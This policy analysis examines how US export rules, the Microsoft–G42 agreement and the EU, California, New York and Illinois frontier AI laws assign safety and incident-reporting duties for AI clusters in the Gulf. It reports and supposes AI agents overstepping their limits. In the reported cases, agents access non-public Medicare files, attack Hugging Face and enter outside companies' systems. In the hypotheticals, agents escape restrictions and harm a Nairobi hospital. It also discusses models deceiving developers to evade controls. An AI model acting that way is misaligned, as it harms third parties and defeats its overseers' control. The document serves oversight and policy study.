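The rule that abolished it is the closest thing in US law to a set of duties on foreign data centers. BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026 and it took effect the same day, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so BIS may still change it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

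The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center outside the United States that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

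BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures the computing power of one chip:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per number)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The limit of 12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so a covered customer passes it with the 758th H100. Passing the limit with Nvidia's newer GB300 systems takes four racks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

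A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Running for two months at 40 percent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the 10²⁶ at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run. But it is plenty for serving a finished model, because one server with eight H100s can run a copy of many large models. A safety rule that used the 758-chip threshold would cover many harmless training runs and still miss a dangerous model running on one server.

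BIS enforces the limit by requiring chip sellers to question their buyers. Before Nvidia ships chips to an operator in Abu Dhabi, it must get information about how the operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the operator will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that Nvidia knows of a forbidden use, unless Nvidia resolves the doubt first. The operator is not legally required to answer, but it may not get the chips if it doesn't.

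Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing work among "linked data centers", which share work over a network, because BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies receive across them. BIS also counts indirect use, so an operator needs to know something about its customers' customers. If a company in Singapore rents machines from an operator in Abu Dhabi and trains a model for a Chinese company, the rule can apply to the operator, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

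The duties continue after delivery. When an operator puts installed chips to a restricted use, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips stay in place. The requirement covers anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that did not import it, and there is no exception for data centers run by US companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already provide significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Under the export control statute, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, which could be billions of dollars for a large cluster.

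A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They don't cover how the chips are used.

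None of the five countries is in the Gulf. The UAE keeps the arrangement from July, under which approved companies need no license, and BIS will presume approval for the others. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports the same presumption for the export-control group that includes Saudi Arabia. Humain still has to apply for each purchase, but the presumption would make it harder for an official to refuse or to add a safety condition.

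The rule may also exceed BIS's legal powers, since the agency had backed a bill to extend export controls to cloud access. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but has not become law.

The law firms' accounts of the rule don't suggest any duty to test a model or report an accident. Suppose the attacker in the hospital case was a private citizen of Brazil who paid for a finished model running in Abu Dhabi. The attack would have gone ahead even if the operator had screened every customer perfectly, answered all of Nvidia's questions and kept far below the limit for Chinese companies. The rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS had never enforced that control, but it was the part of the older rules that dealt most directly with models.

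Some of the existing legal tools would still suit a safety duty. A law could presume that an operator knows a model is untested if the developer will not show the operator any test results. The operator would only have to obtain the results and keep them for inspectors, not judge them. The principle that a change of use needs new approval could also cover fine-tuning, as long as someone told the operator about it. BIS has long attached duties to licenses. In January, it issued a rule in the Federal Register that made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening out unauthorized remote users. A condition requiring incident reports could be written in much the same way, although the statute may not support rules about accidents as readily as it supports rules about China.

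### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft took on some duties in the UAE by contract before any of these rules existed. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that accompanied Microsoft's April 2024 investment in G42 is between the two companies. Microsoft announced that it would ensure the "secure, trusted, and responsible" development and deployment of AI. That wording is broad enough to include safety testing, but the companies have not published the agreement's text.

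Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described parts of the agreement to Reuters the following month. G42 has to know who is using Microsoft's technology and may not let Chinese firms train models with it. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can demand financial penalties and take the dispute to arbitration in London, so it does not have to rely on Emirati courts. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so Microsoft could pursue G42's assets in many places. A committee oversees compliance but has published no findings.

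The agreement is easier to enforce than most promises in this field because it gives Microsoft, which has lawyers and money, a way to collect damages from G42, which has assets abroad. Its weakness is that Microsoft decides whether to bring a claim. Microsoft owns shares in G42, and its president, Smith, sits on G42's board, so a large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment and embarrass Smith. Only the parties to a contract can start arbitration, and it is usually confidential, so the hospital would get nothing from the London tribunal and might never learn of the case.

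The agreement mostly sets out the facility owner's obligations to the operator. A safety duty would also have to make the operator accountable to another party. The Commerce Department could make a similar agreement a condition of a license, reserve the right to see its text and the committee's records, and penalize an operator that knew of a breach and did not act.

### How much an operator can see

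Cloud companies object that they can't report customer activity they can't see. Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are the hardest example, both for these companies and for anyone who wants to rely on them.

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit kept a vast store of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and Ireland. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it commissioned a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It switched off some services to a unit of the ministry.

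This can be read as proof that operators are nearly useless as monitors. Microsoft ran the servers for years but learned about the use from journalists, and missed it in its first review. According to *The Guardian*, the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted.

But Microsoft reached its conclusion without opening the customer's files. Smith said the second review relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. So an operator with a reason to look may be able to notice that something is wrong without invading its customers' privacy. In May, nothing obliged Microsoft to look hard. A legal duty to review unusual accounts, with a penalty for careless reviews, would change that, though nobody can say how likely it would have been to catch this customer.

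The Israeli case is also harder to detect than many AI accidents would be. Stored recordings look like any other large archive, whereas an escaped agent that attacks other networks sends out traffic. The hospital case lies between the two, because the attack might come from the criminal's own computer while the model in Abu Dhabi supplied only text and code. A duty to detect should therefore cover network attacks, stolen weights and unexplained use of machines. Holding the operator responsible for a model's harmful answers that it had no right to read would lead either to extensive surveillance or to many fines for harm it could not have detected.

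### Investors, rivals and developers

The large cloud operators have billions of dollars invested in their biggest customers, so they have more reason to hide a customer's accident than a bank has to hide a stranger's fraud. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the developer's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. An operator that reported a serious accident at one of these developers would hurt its own shareholders, as Microsoft would if it penalised G42.

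Safety duties could give cloud operators too much information about their competitors. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. A rival would benefit from knowing the size and timing of a training run, or from learning early that a model had failed a safety test. A developer might reasonably refuse to give test results to a competitor's cloud division, even if the division had a good reason to ask.

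Some operators are also the model's developer. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company in this position should not escape the duties by calling its use of the machines internal. Applying the duties to internal use would at least ensure that the records are kept. At Stargate UAE, a government could also name Oracle, or another company without a stake in the model, to keep a second set of logs.

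Legislators can reduce the first two problems by leaving the operator little to decide. If the law requires reports of any "serious safety concern", an operator that is also an investor can decide that no concern is serious. A duty to report within a day that machines in a given cluster have attacked an outside system leaves less room for judgment, and an inspector can later compare the report with the network logs. Test results could go to a government body such as CAISI, which would tell the operator only that it had received them. Banks handle similar conflicts with separate compliance staff who are barred from sharing what they learn with the traders. Cloud companies could do the same, though about as much information would leak as it does at banks.

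### Clusters without a US operator

A duty that bound only US operators would miss G42's reported one-fifth share of the Emirati chips. One year's share, 100,000 H100s, would be enough for training at the frontier, since G42 could use it to pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the same 40 percent of peak speed. The duty would also miss all of Humain's planned Nvidia clusters, where Humain has every role except the government's and an outside check would be most useful.

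The gap could grow if complying with the duty were expensive. G42 could offer the same chips in the same country without the US requirements, and customers who wanted to hide what they were doing would have the strongest reason to switch.

The November rule offers a way around this. It applies to whoever holds American chips, whatever the company's nationality, so it already binds G42 and Humain. Congress could also require operators that use these chips to report incidents. Every such operator in the Gulf would then have the same duty, so US companies would not lose customers to neighbouring operators.

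This wider duty would be harder to enforce and to justify. A US court can fine Microsoft, but the main sanction against Humain is to stop selling it chips. The sovereignty objection is also stronger when the company and the site are Saudi and only the hardware is American. The US government accepts that objection in other fields. For example, a Saudi hospital isn't expected to report to it every patient injured by an American scanner.

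### An American company policing Abu Dhabi

An Emirati official might accept that US law follows US companies abroad and still dislike the duty, because a foreign company's employees would monitor the use of machines that Emirati ministries depend on, report some of it to a foreign government, and switch off services when they saw fit. The official could point to the Israeli case, in which an American company withdrew services from a foreign defence ministry under its own terms of service, without a court order. Many people thought the company should have done so much earlier, but any government that rents American machines can see that the same could happen to it.

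Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight through operators could make it harder for US companies to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. Abu Dhabi could respond to such oversight by moving its most sensitive work to G42's machines, where the US operator could not see it.

The Israeli case also shows that Microsoft had the power to cut off a customer before any law gave it safety duties. A statute or an agreement with the host government could limit that power by listing the events that allow a suspension, requiring the operator to tell the Emirati authorities at the same time as Washington, and giving the customer a quick way to appeal. Such rules would protect an Emirati ministry better than a contract that lets the company decide alone.

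The UAE has also accepted some checks by American companies. G42 agreed to customer checks in its contract with Microsoft, and data centers in the country must now describe their customer screening to chip sellers, who must be able to pass the information to BIS. But the UAE's acceptance of customer checks does not mean it would accept a foreign company monitoring what those customers do. The least intrusive duties are to preserve logs on site and to stop an attack on an outside network. An engineer can block a machine that is attacking a hospital without reading the request that started the attack or knowing which official sent it.

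## Binding the model developer

The engineer who blocks that machine still cannot say whether anyone tested the model running on it. The developer can, because it either ran the tests or decided not to. The argument for making the developer the duty-bearer goes roughly like this:

1. Only the developer has the weights and the knowledge of training that safety testing needs.
2. A duty attached to the model applies wherever the model runs, so a developer cannot shed the duty by moving to Abu Dhabi.
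3. The existing frontier AI laws already bind developers, so legislators can extend a working system instead of inventing one.

### What the laws make a developer test

The first premise holds for closed models. It is weaker once a customer has fine-tuned a model, and it fails for open-weight models, which anyone can test. It also means only that the developer can test, and the American laws do less than one might expect to make it do so.

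The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they "approach" setting danger thresholds, assessing their models and using outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify any tests or passing scores, so a company could comply by following a thin framework but would risk a penalty if it promised thorough tests and then skipped one.

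A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it makes a new model available to a third party. Abu Dhabi's government departments are third parties, so on the law's wording OpenAI would have to publish this summary even for a model it served only to them. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a US federal contract. It makes no such exceptions for foreign governments, so a confidentiality clause in an Emirati contract would not excuse a developer from publishing.

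Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them. The act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Providers must use state-of-the-art evaluation protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The security duty makes a developer with European customers answerable for the security of a building in Abu Dhabi that G42 owns, which the developer would have to secure through its contracts with G42 and the cloud operator.

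A code of practice written by independent experts for the European Commission in 2025 turns these general requirements into procedures. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds it.

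### Four laws compared

New York and Illinois followed California. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts to apply the same month. It uses the same core template as the California and New York laws but also requires outside audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

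| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Four kinds, three of which require injury or very large damage | As in California | As in California |
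| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
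| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million, in the version the state Senate passed |
| Conduct in a foreign data center | Covered if the provider places the model on the EU market | No territorial clause | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | No territorial clause in the reporting duty |

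All four laws bind the developer, and none places a similar duty on data center owners or cloud operators as such. The third premise is therefore true, but it is weak evidence that binding the developer is right for the Gulf, because the American legislators were mostly thinking about companies that build and sell models in their own states.

The American penalties are small. Only large developers can be fined, and a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly group revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalty. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates no right for victims to sue, and neither did the Illinois General Assembly's bill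 in the version the Senate passed. Victims can still sue under other laws that allow it.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. It can be any of these:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion, in a single event;
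- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hospital case fits none of them. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, which did what a person told it to do. Even if the attack had injured 60 patients, it would not have qualified, because the states count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On this reading, OpenAI could learn that a customer had used its model to shut down a hospital and not have to report it to any state.

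The European definition is wider, covering an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack on a hospital would probably qualify. Under the code of practice, a developer should file a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer might argue that a hospital in Nairobi falls outside the act because the act protects people in Europe, and the text doesn't clearly settle the question.

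The UAE should be less troubled by what the states require in a report than hospitals should be by the definition of an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California's and New York's forms require the same information, plus whether the incident involved internal use. These requirements come close to the bare first report that would avoid most conflicts with local secrecy law.

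### No federal law, and an accord that nobody can enforce

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The main dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House released a four-page framework in March. The framework preempts nothing, as the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out, and a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order alone. The state laws therefore stand unless a court or Congress displaces them.

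The federal proposals also place safety duties on the developer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill covering developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would require them to report incidents to federal and state regulators within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. Private verification bodies certified by CAISI would audit each company twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

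The sponsors later divided the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety duties and would put the lightest requirements on companies that only use models built by others, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would not override more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

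Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that states may move faster than Congress. This matters more for data centers in Abu Dhabi than for those in Chicago, because a state such as California can fine a company but has no embassy and no say over chip exports. It would also be an odd partner for an Emirati ministry that wanted to exchange incident reports. A federal agency could handle fines, chip exports and incident reports under one agreement.

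The White House has obtained voluntary promises instead. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories include most of the leading American developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which run or expect to run clusters in the Gulf, did not sign, and neither did any Gulf company. An audit of a whole company would presumably include its work in Abu Dhabi, but if the company kept the auditor out, nobody could use the accord to force it to give access.

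### A model trained and used in Abu Dhabi

The second premise, that a duty follows the model wherever it runs, should be tested on a harder case than a model sold everywhere. Suppose that a US developer based in San Francisco trains a model on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its own staff there use the model to write software, but the company never sells it in Europe or gives any customer access to it. An agent running on the model then bypasses its restrictions and breaks into another firm's network, but nobody is hurt.

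The EU act probably does not apply to this developer. It covers providers who place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. Under the definition attached to *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, which this developer has not done.

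There is a serious argument that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the act, a provider's model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that frontier developers do this when they give staff an internal model with the tools and permissions it needs. The recital exempts purely internal processes under certain conditions but, in the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

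Apollo's argument seems good for a developer whose engineers in Dublin use the model. It is much weaker if the engineers are in Abu Dhabi, because the act defines putting into service as supplying a system for use in the Union, and a recital that explains the articles cannot extend them outside it. A different clause covers foreign providers and deployers when a system's output is used in the Union, and it might apply if the software written in Abu Dhabi ran in Paris. But that clause refers to AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 fall on providers of models, so it would probably not impose the duty to test.

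New York's act applies only to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so on the facts so far it doesn't cover this model. It probably would if one team of engineers in a Manhattan office had worked on the training run. Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model partly in the state. Illinois's reporting duty has no such limit, but a court would want some connection between the state and the accident, and there is none here.

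California's law fits best. It defines a frontier developer by who trained the model and how much computing power they used, regardless of where the chips were. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The developer could object that California courts generally presume a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature indicated otherwise. The attorney general could answer that the head office writes the framework and files the summary, or fails to do so, in California. That is a good answer for a company in San Francisco but would be a poor one for a company in Texas.

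So one of the four laws probably binds the developer, and even that one might not require it to report the break-in. The attack hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would be reportable only if the agent had deceived the developer to get out and so shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to decide whether the agent had done so. The UAE could demand a report on territorial grounds, but it has published no rule requiring one.

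Much of this would change if the developer also offered the model in New York or France. Offering it to even one New York bank would bring the model under the RAISE Act, whose reporting duty is not limited to incidents in the state, and offering it in France would bring it under Article 55. A duty attached to the model can therefore reach a foreign data center, as the second premise claims, but only when the model or its developer has a presence in the jurisdiction that made the law. Most commercial frontier models meet this condition because their developers want customers in New York and Europe. The gap in coverage is widest for models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

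### Who knew first in 2026

Three groups of incidents this year show how well developers notice and report what their own models do.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company took between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. The report would have been at least a week late under a 72-hour rule but might have been on time under California's 15-day rule.

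None of the three state definitions would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare case, since opening files injures nobody. OpenAI told the government anyway, which is some evidence that a developer will report without being forced to. But outsiders know only about incidents that somebody disclosed, so they would miss any that a company kept secret.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI took another four days, until 20 July, to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had the records that could identify its agents, but the damage to Hugging Face was easier to notice than the evidence in those records.

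These two cases show a weakness in every deadline in the table. Each deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. New York and Illinois improve on California slightly because their deadlines start running once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it has reached no formal conclusion, but the developer still has to learn those facts. A duty to monitor agents, with a penalty for failing to notice what a competent company would have noticed, would address the problem more directly.

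The Hugging Face case also suggests that victims need a way to report. All three states let members of the public report, but officials are required to review only the reports that developers send and can choose whether to review the others. If officials had skipped Hugging Face's report, they would have missed the earliest warning.

In the third group, models made by Meta and Google entered the systems of outside companies while a contractor was testing the models. The contractor was better placed than either developer to notice the intrusions first. But it had not trained the models, so it would not count as a frontier developer under any of the three state laws and would not have to report. The developers would have to report the incident if it qualified, but not until they learned of it.

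A developer could close this gap by contractually requiring anyone who tests its models to report trouble within hours. Legislators could go further and treat a developer as knowing about a problem as soon as its contractor does. Developers would then choose their contractors more carefully. The rule would suit the Gulf, where a developer may depend on an operator's engineers, a local reseller and an outside tester, any of whom might see an accident before the developer does.

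### Gulf developers

A critic could argue that American laws for developers do not cover the most important developers in the Gulf, because the Emirati institute TII, Humain and G42 train their own models outside the United States.

For now these models are too small for the argument to have much practical force. TII's best-known large model, Falcon 180B, came out in 2023 with 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens of training text. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the two numbers and then multiplies by six:

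6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 4% of the American threshold and less than half of the European one. ALLaM, the Arabic model behind Humain's chatbot, has 34 billion weights. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, builds on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The hardware would allow much more. If each of the 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington authorised for Humain has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Humain gets 40 percent of that, the cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. Humain would also need engineers and data, which are harder to buy, but lawmakers who want a law to last should not assume that Humain will never get them.

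If Humain did train such a model, its size would not keep it out of the "large" category, because the revenue test includes affiliates (companies under common control) and the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain controls many other companies. State ownership might still protect it. New York and Illinois define a "person" with a list of companies, corporations and similar bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". TII, as a government research institute, has a fair argument that it isn't a person. Humain and G42 are on the list as companies, but a lawyer for Humain would point out that "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. SB 53 does not define "person".

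These laws could reach a Gulf developer only if it had some link to the states that made them, and a fine would be hard to collect if the developer's money was in Riyadh. Europe has more leverage over companies that want to sell there. Its AI Act requires foreign providers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the Union who can receive orders. A Gulf developer that sold only at home would be outside all four laws, but Saudi or Emirati law could bind it, and so could conditions on the chips it buys.

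G42 has published a frontier safety policy. California law penalises large frontier developers that fail to comply with their own safety frameworks. The UAE could adopt the same rule by statute, which would make G42's existing promises enforceable even before there is an agreed technical standard.

### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights has no more control over the copies than it would over stolen ones. If a customer in Abu Dhabi uses a copy to attack a hospital, the developer may never find out.

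State law still covers the release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release. The developer must therefore publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it makes the weights available for download. Europe's act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk. Release is the right time to impose a duty, since the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. The test should include how far a competent stranger could weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning.

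Duties that apply after an open model is released work badly. The reporting rules cover any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier model, which, read literally, includes incidents involving copies run by people with no connection to the developer. In practice, the developer would know only what it read in the news about those incidents. New York law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and with an open model that argument would often be correct.

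An outside party that modifies a model usually has no legal duties. California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power or intend to use it. A company in the Gulf that used a thousandth of that to remove a model's safeguards would not qualify. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold. A company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, but a dangerous modification can require far less than either threshold.

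The original developer may also be hard to reach. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American attorney general would have trouble fining one over something that happened in Abu Dhabi. For open models, then, the first premise and much of the second fail. A law that bound only the developer would put no duty on the cloud operator or the host government, which could still act on such a model.

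### Telling the host government

An Emirati official might accept that OpenAI should test its own models but object that the reports would go to the state governments of California and New York. If an AI agent escaped from a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government might learn of it from news reports, even though its police would be the closest to the building.

The statutes give some support to this complaint. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The Illinois list is similar, and neither mentions foreign governments. Both states also exempt the reports from their public records laws, so the Emirati embassy could not obtain one through a public records request. New York lets its new office share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That could include a foreign regulator,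 but the office has no duty to share reports with one.

The 24-hour rule may work better. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". None of the three states limits this to American agencies. The natural reading is that a developer should report an accident in an Abu Dhabi data center to the Emirati authorities. But the provision ends with "and as required by law", so a cautious lawyer might conclude that the developer need not report the accident unless another law requires it. Legislators could remove the doubt by naming the authorities of the country where the model was running.

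Developers may want to delay telling the host government about an accident, or to tell it less. A company that had just signed contracts with Abu Dhabi's government would be reluctant to admit that its agent had escaped there. The US government might also object to sharing the details of a dangerous ability. Neither reason justifies hiding that an accident happened from the government whose people are nearest to it. A first notice could leave out any technical detail that would help someone repeat the attack.

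### Reporting against one's own interest

Under all four laws the developer decides, at least at first, whether an event is serious enough to report, and its revenue and next release may depend on that decision. The fourth kind of incident in the state laws makes it especially easy to decide against reporting, because the developer has to judge whether its own model's deception showed a "materially increased" risk. Honest engineers could disagree about that, and a manager close to a launch has a reason to side with those who see less risk.

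A $1 million penalty is probably too small to support the usual reply that a developer with a duty to report has more to lose by hiding an incident than by disclosing it. A delayed launch can cost a large developer much more, so a company that cared only about money might take the risk, especially if it thought nobody would find out. The European maximum of 3 percent of turnover is a more serious threat. The damage to a company's reputation might be greater still, but only if somebody revealed the accident it had concealed.

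Employees are most likely to reveal a danger at a model developer. California forbids frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A large developer must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them each month what it has done in response. If an employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

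Whistleblower protections are likely to be weakest in foreign data centers. An engineer who lives and works in Abu Dhabi, perhaps for a local subsidiary, would have trouble relying on California's Labor Code. Emirati law might treat the disclosure as a breach of confidence, and a foreign worker who loses a job there can lose the right to stay. The law could require a developer to extend the same protection by contract to its staff abroad, but the contract would not protect them from prosecution.

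Illinois adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and could use them to compare the incidents in the developer's internal records with the ones it reported, including incidents at a cluster in the Gulf. But the auditor's main task is to check compliance with the framework and transparency rules. The reporting duty is in a different section of the act, so a narrow audit might not include this comparison.

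From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form. A low number would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident leaves out both the Medicare files and the hospital case.

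## Dividing the duties among the three

The main attraction of dividing the duties is that a developer is more likely to report an accident in Abu Dhabi if it knows that the cloud operator has to report it too. Lawmakers can divide the duties in several ways. They can make one party answerable for everything and leave it to settle the other parties' roles by contract, or they can make each party answerable for its own acts. They can also give one party the main duty and require another to step in if the first fails. Or they can make the parties jointly liable, so that a victim can recover the whole loss from any of them.

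### An accident in Nairobi

Suppose a US developer runs an AI agent on a cluster in Abu Dhabi. A US cloud operator manages the cluster, and G42 owns the building. The agent is assigned to look for faults in a software company's products, with the company's consent. It exceeds its instructions, gets into the company's network, and from there reaches a hospital in Nairobi that uses the software. The hospital's laboratory system fails for two days, and a patient suffers lasting harm because a blood test comes back late. Nobody ordered the attack, so this is a control incident rather than misuse.

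Some facts about who can detect and stop a problem are the same under any law. The hospital notices the problem first but does not know the cause. The operator may notice odd traffic leaving the cluster. The developer has a record of what the agent did but may not have read it, and G42 probably notices nothing. The developer can stop the agent, the operator can disconnect the machines, G42 can cut the power, and the Emirati authorities can order any of them to act. The law mainly affects who has a reason to look, who has to report what they find and who pays.

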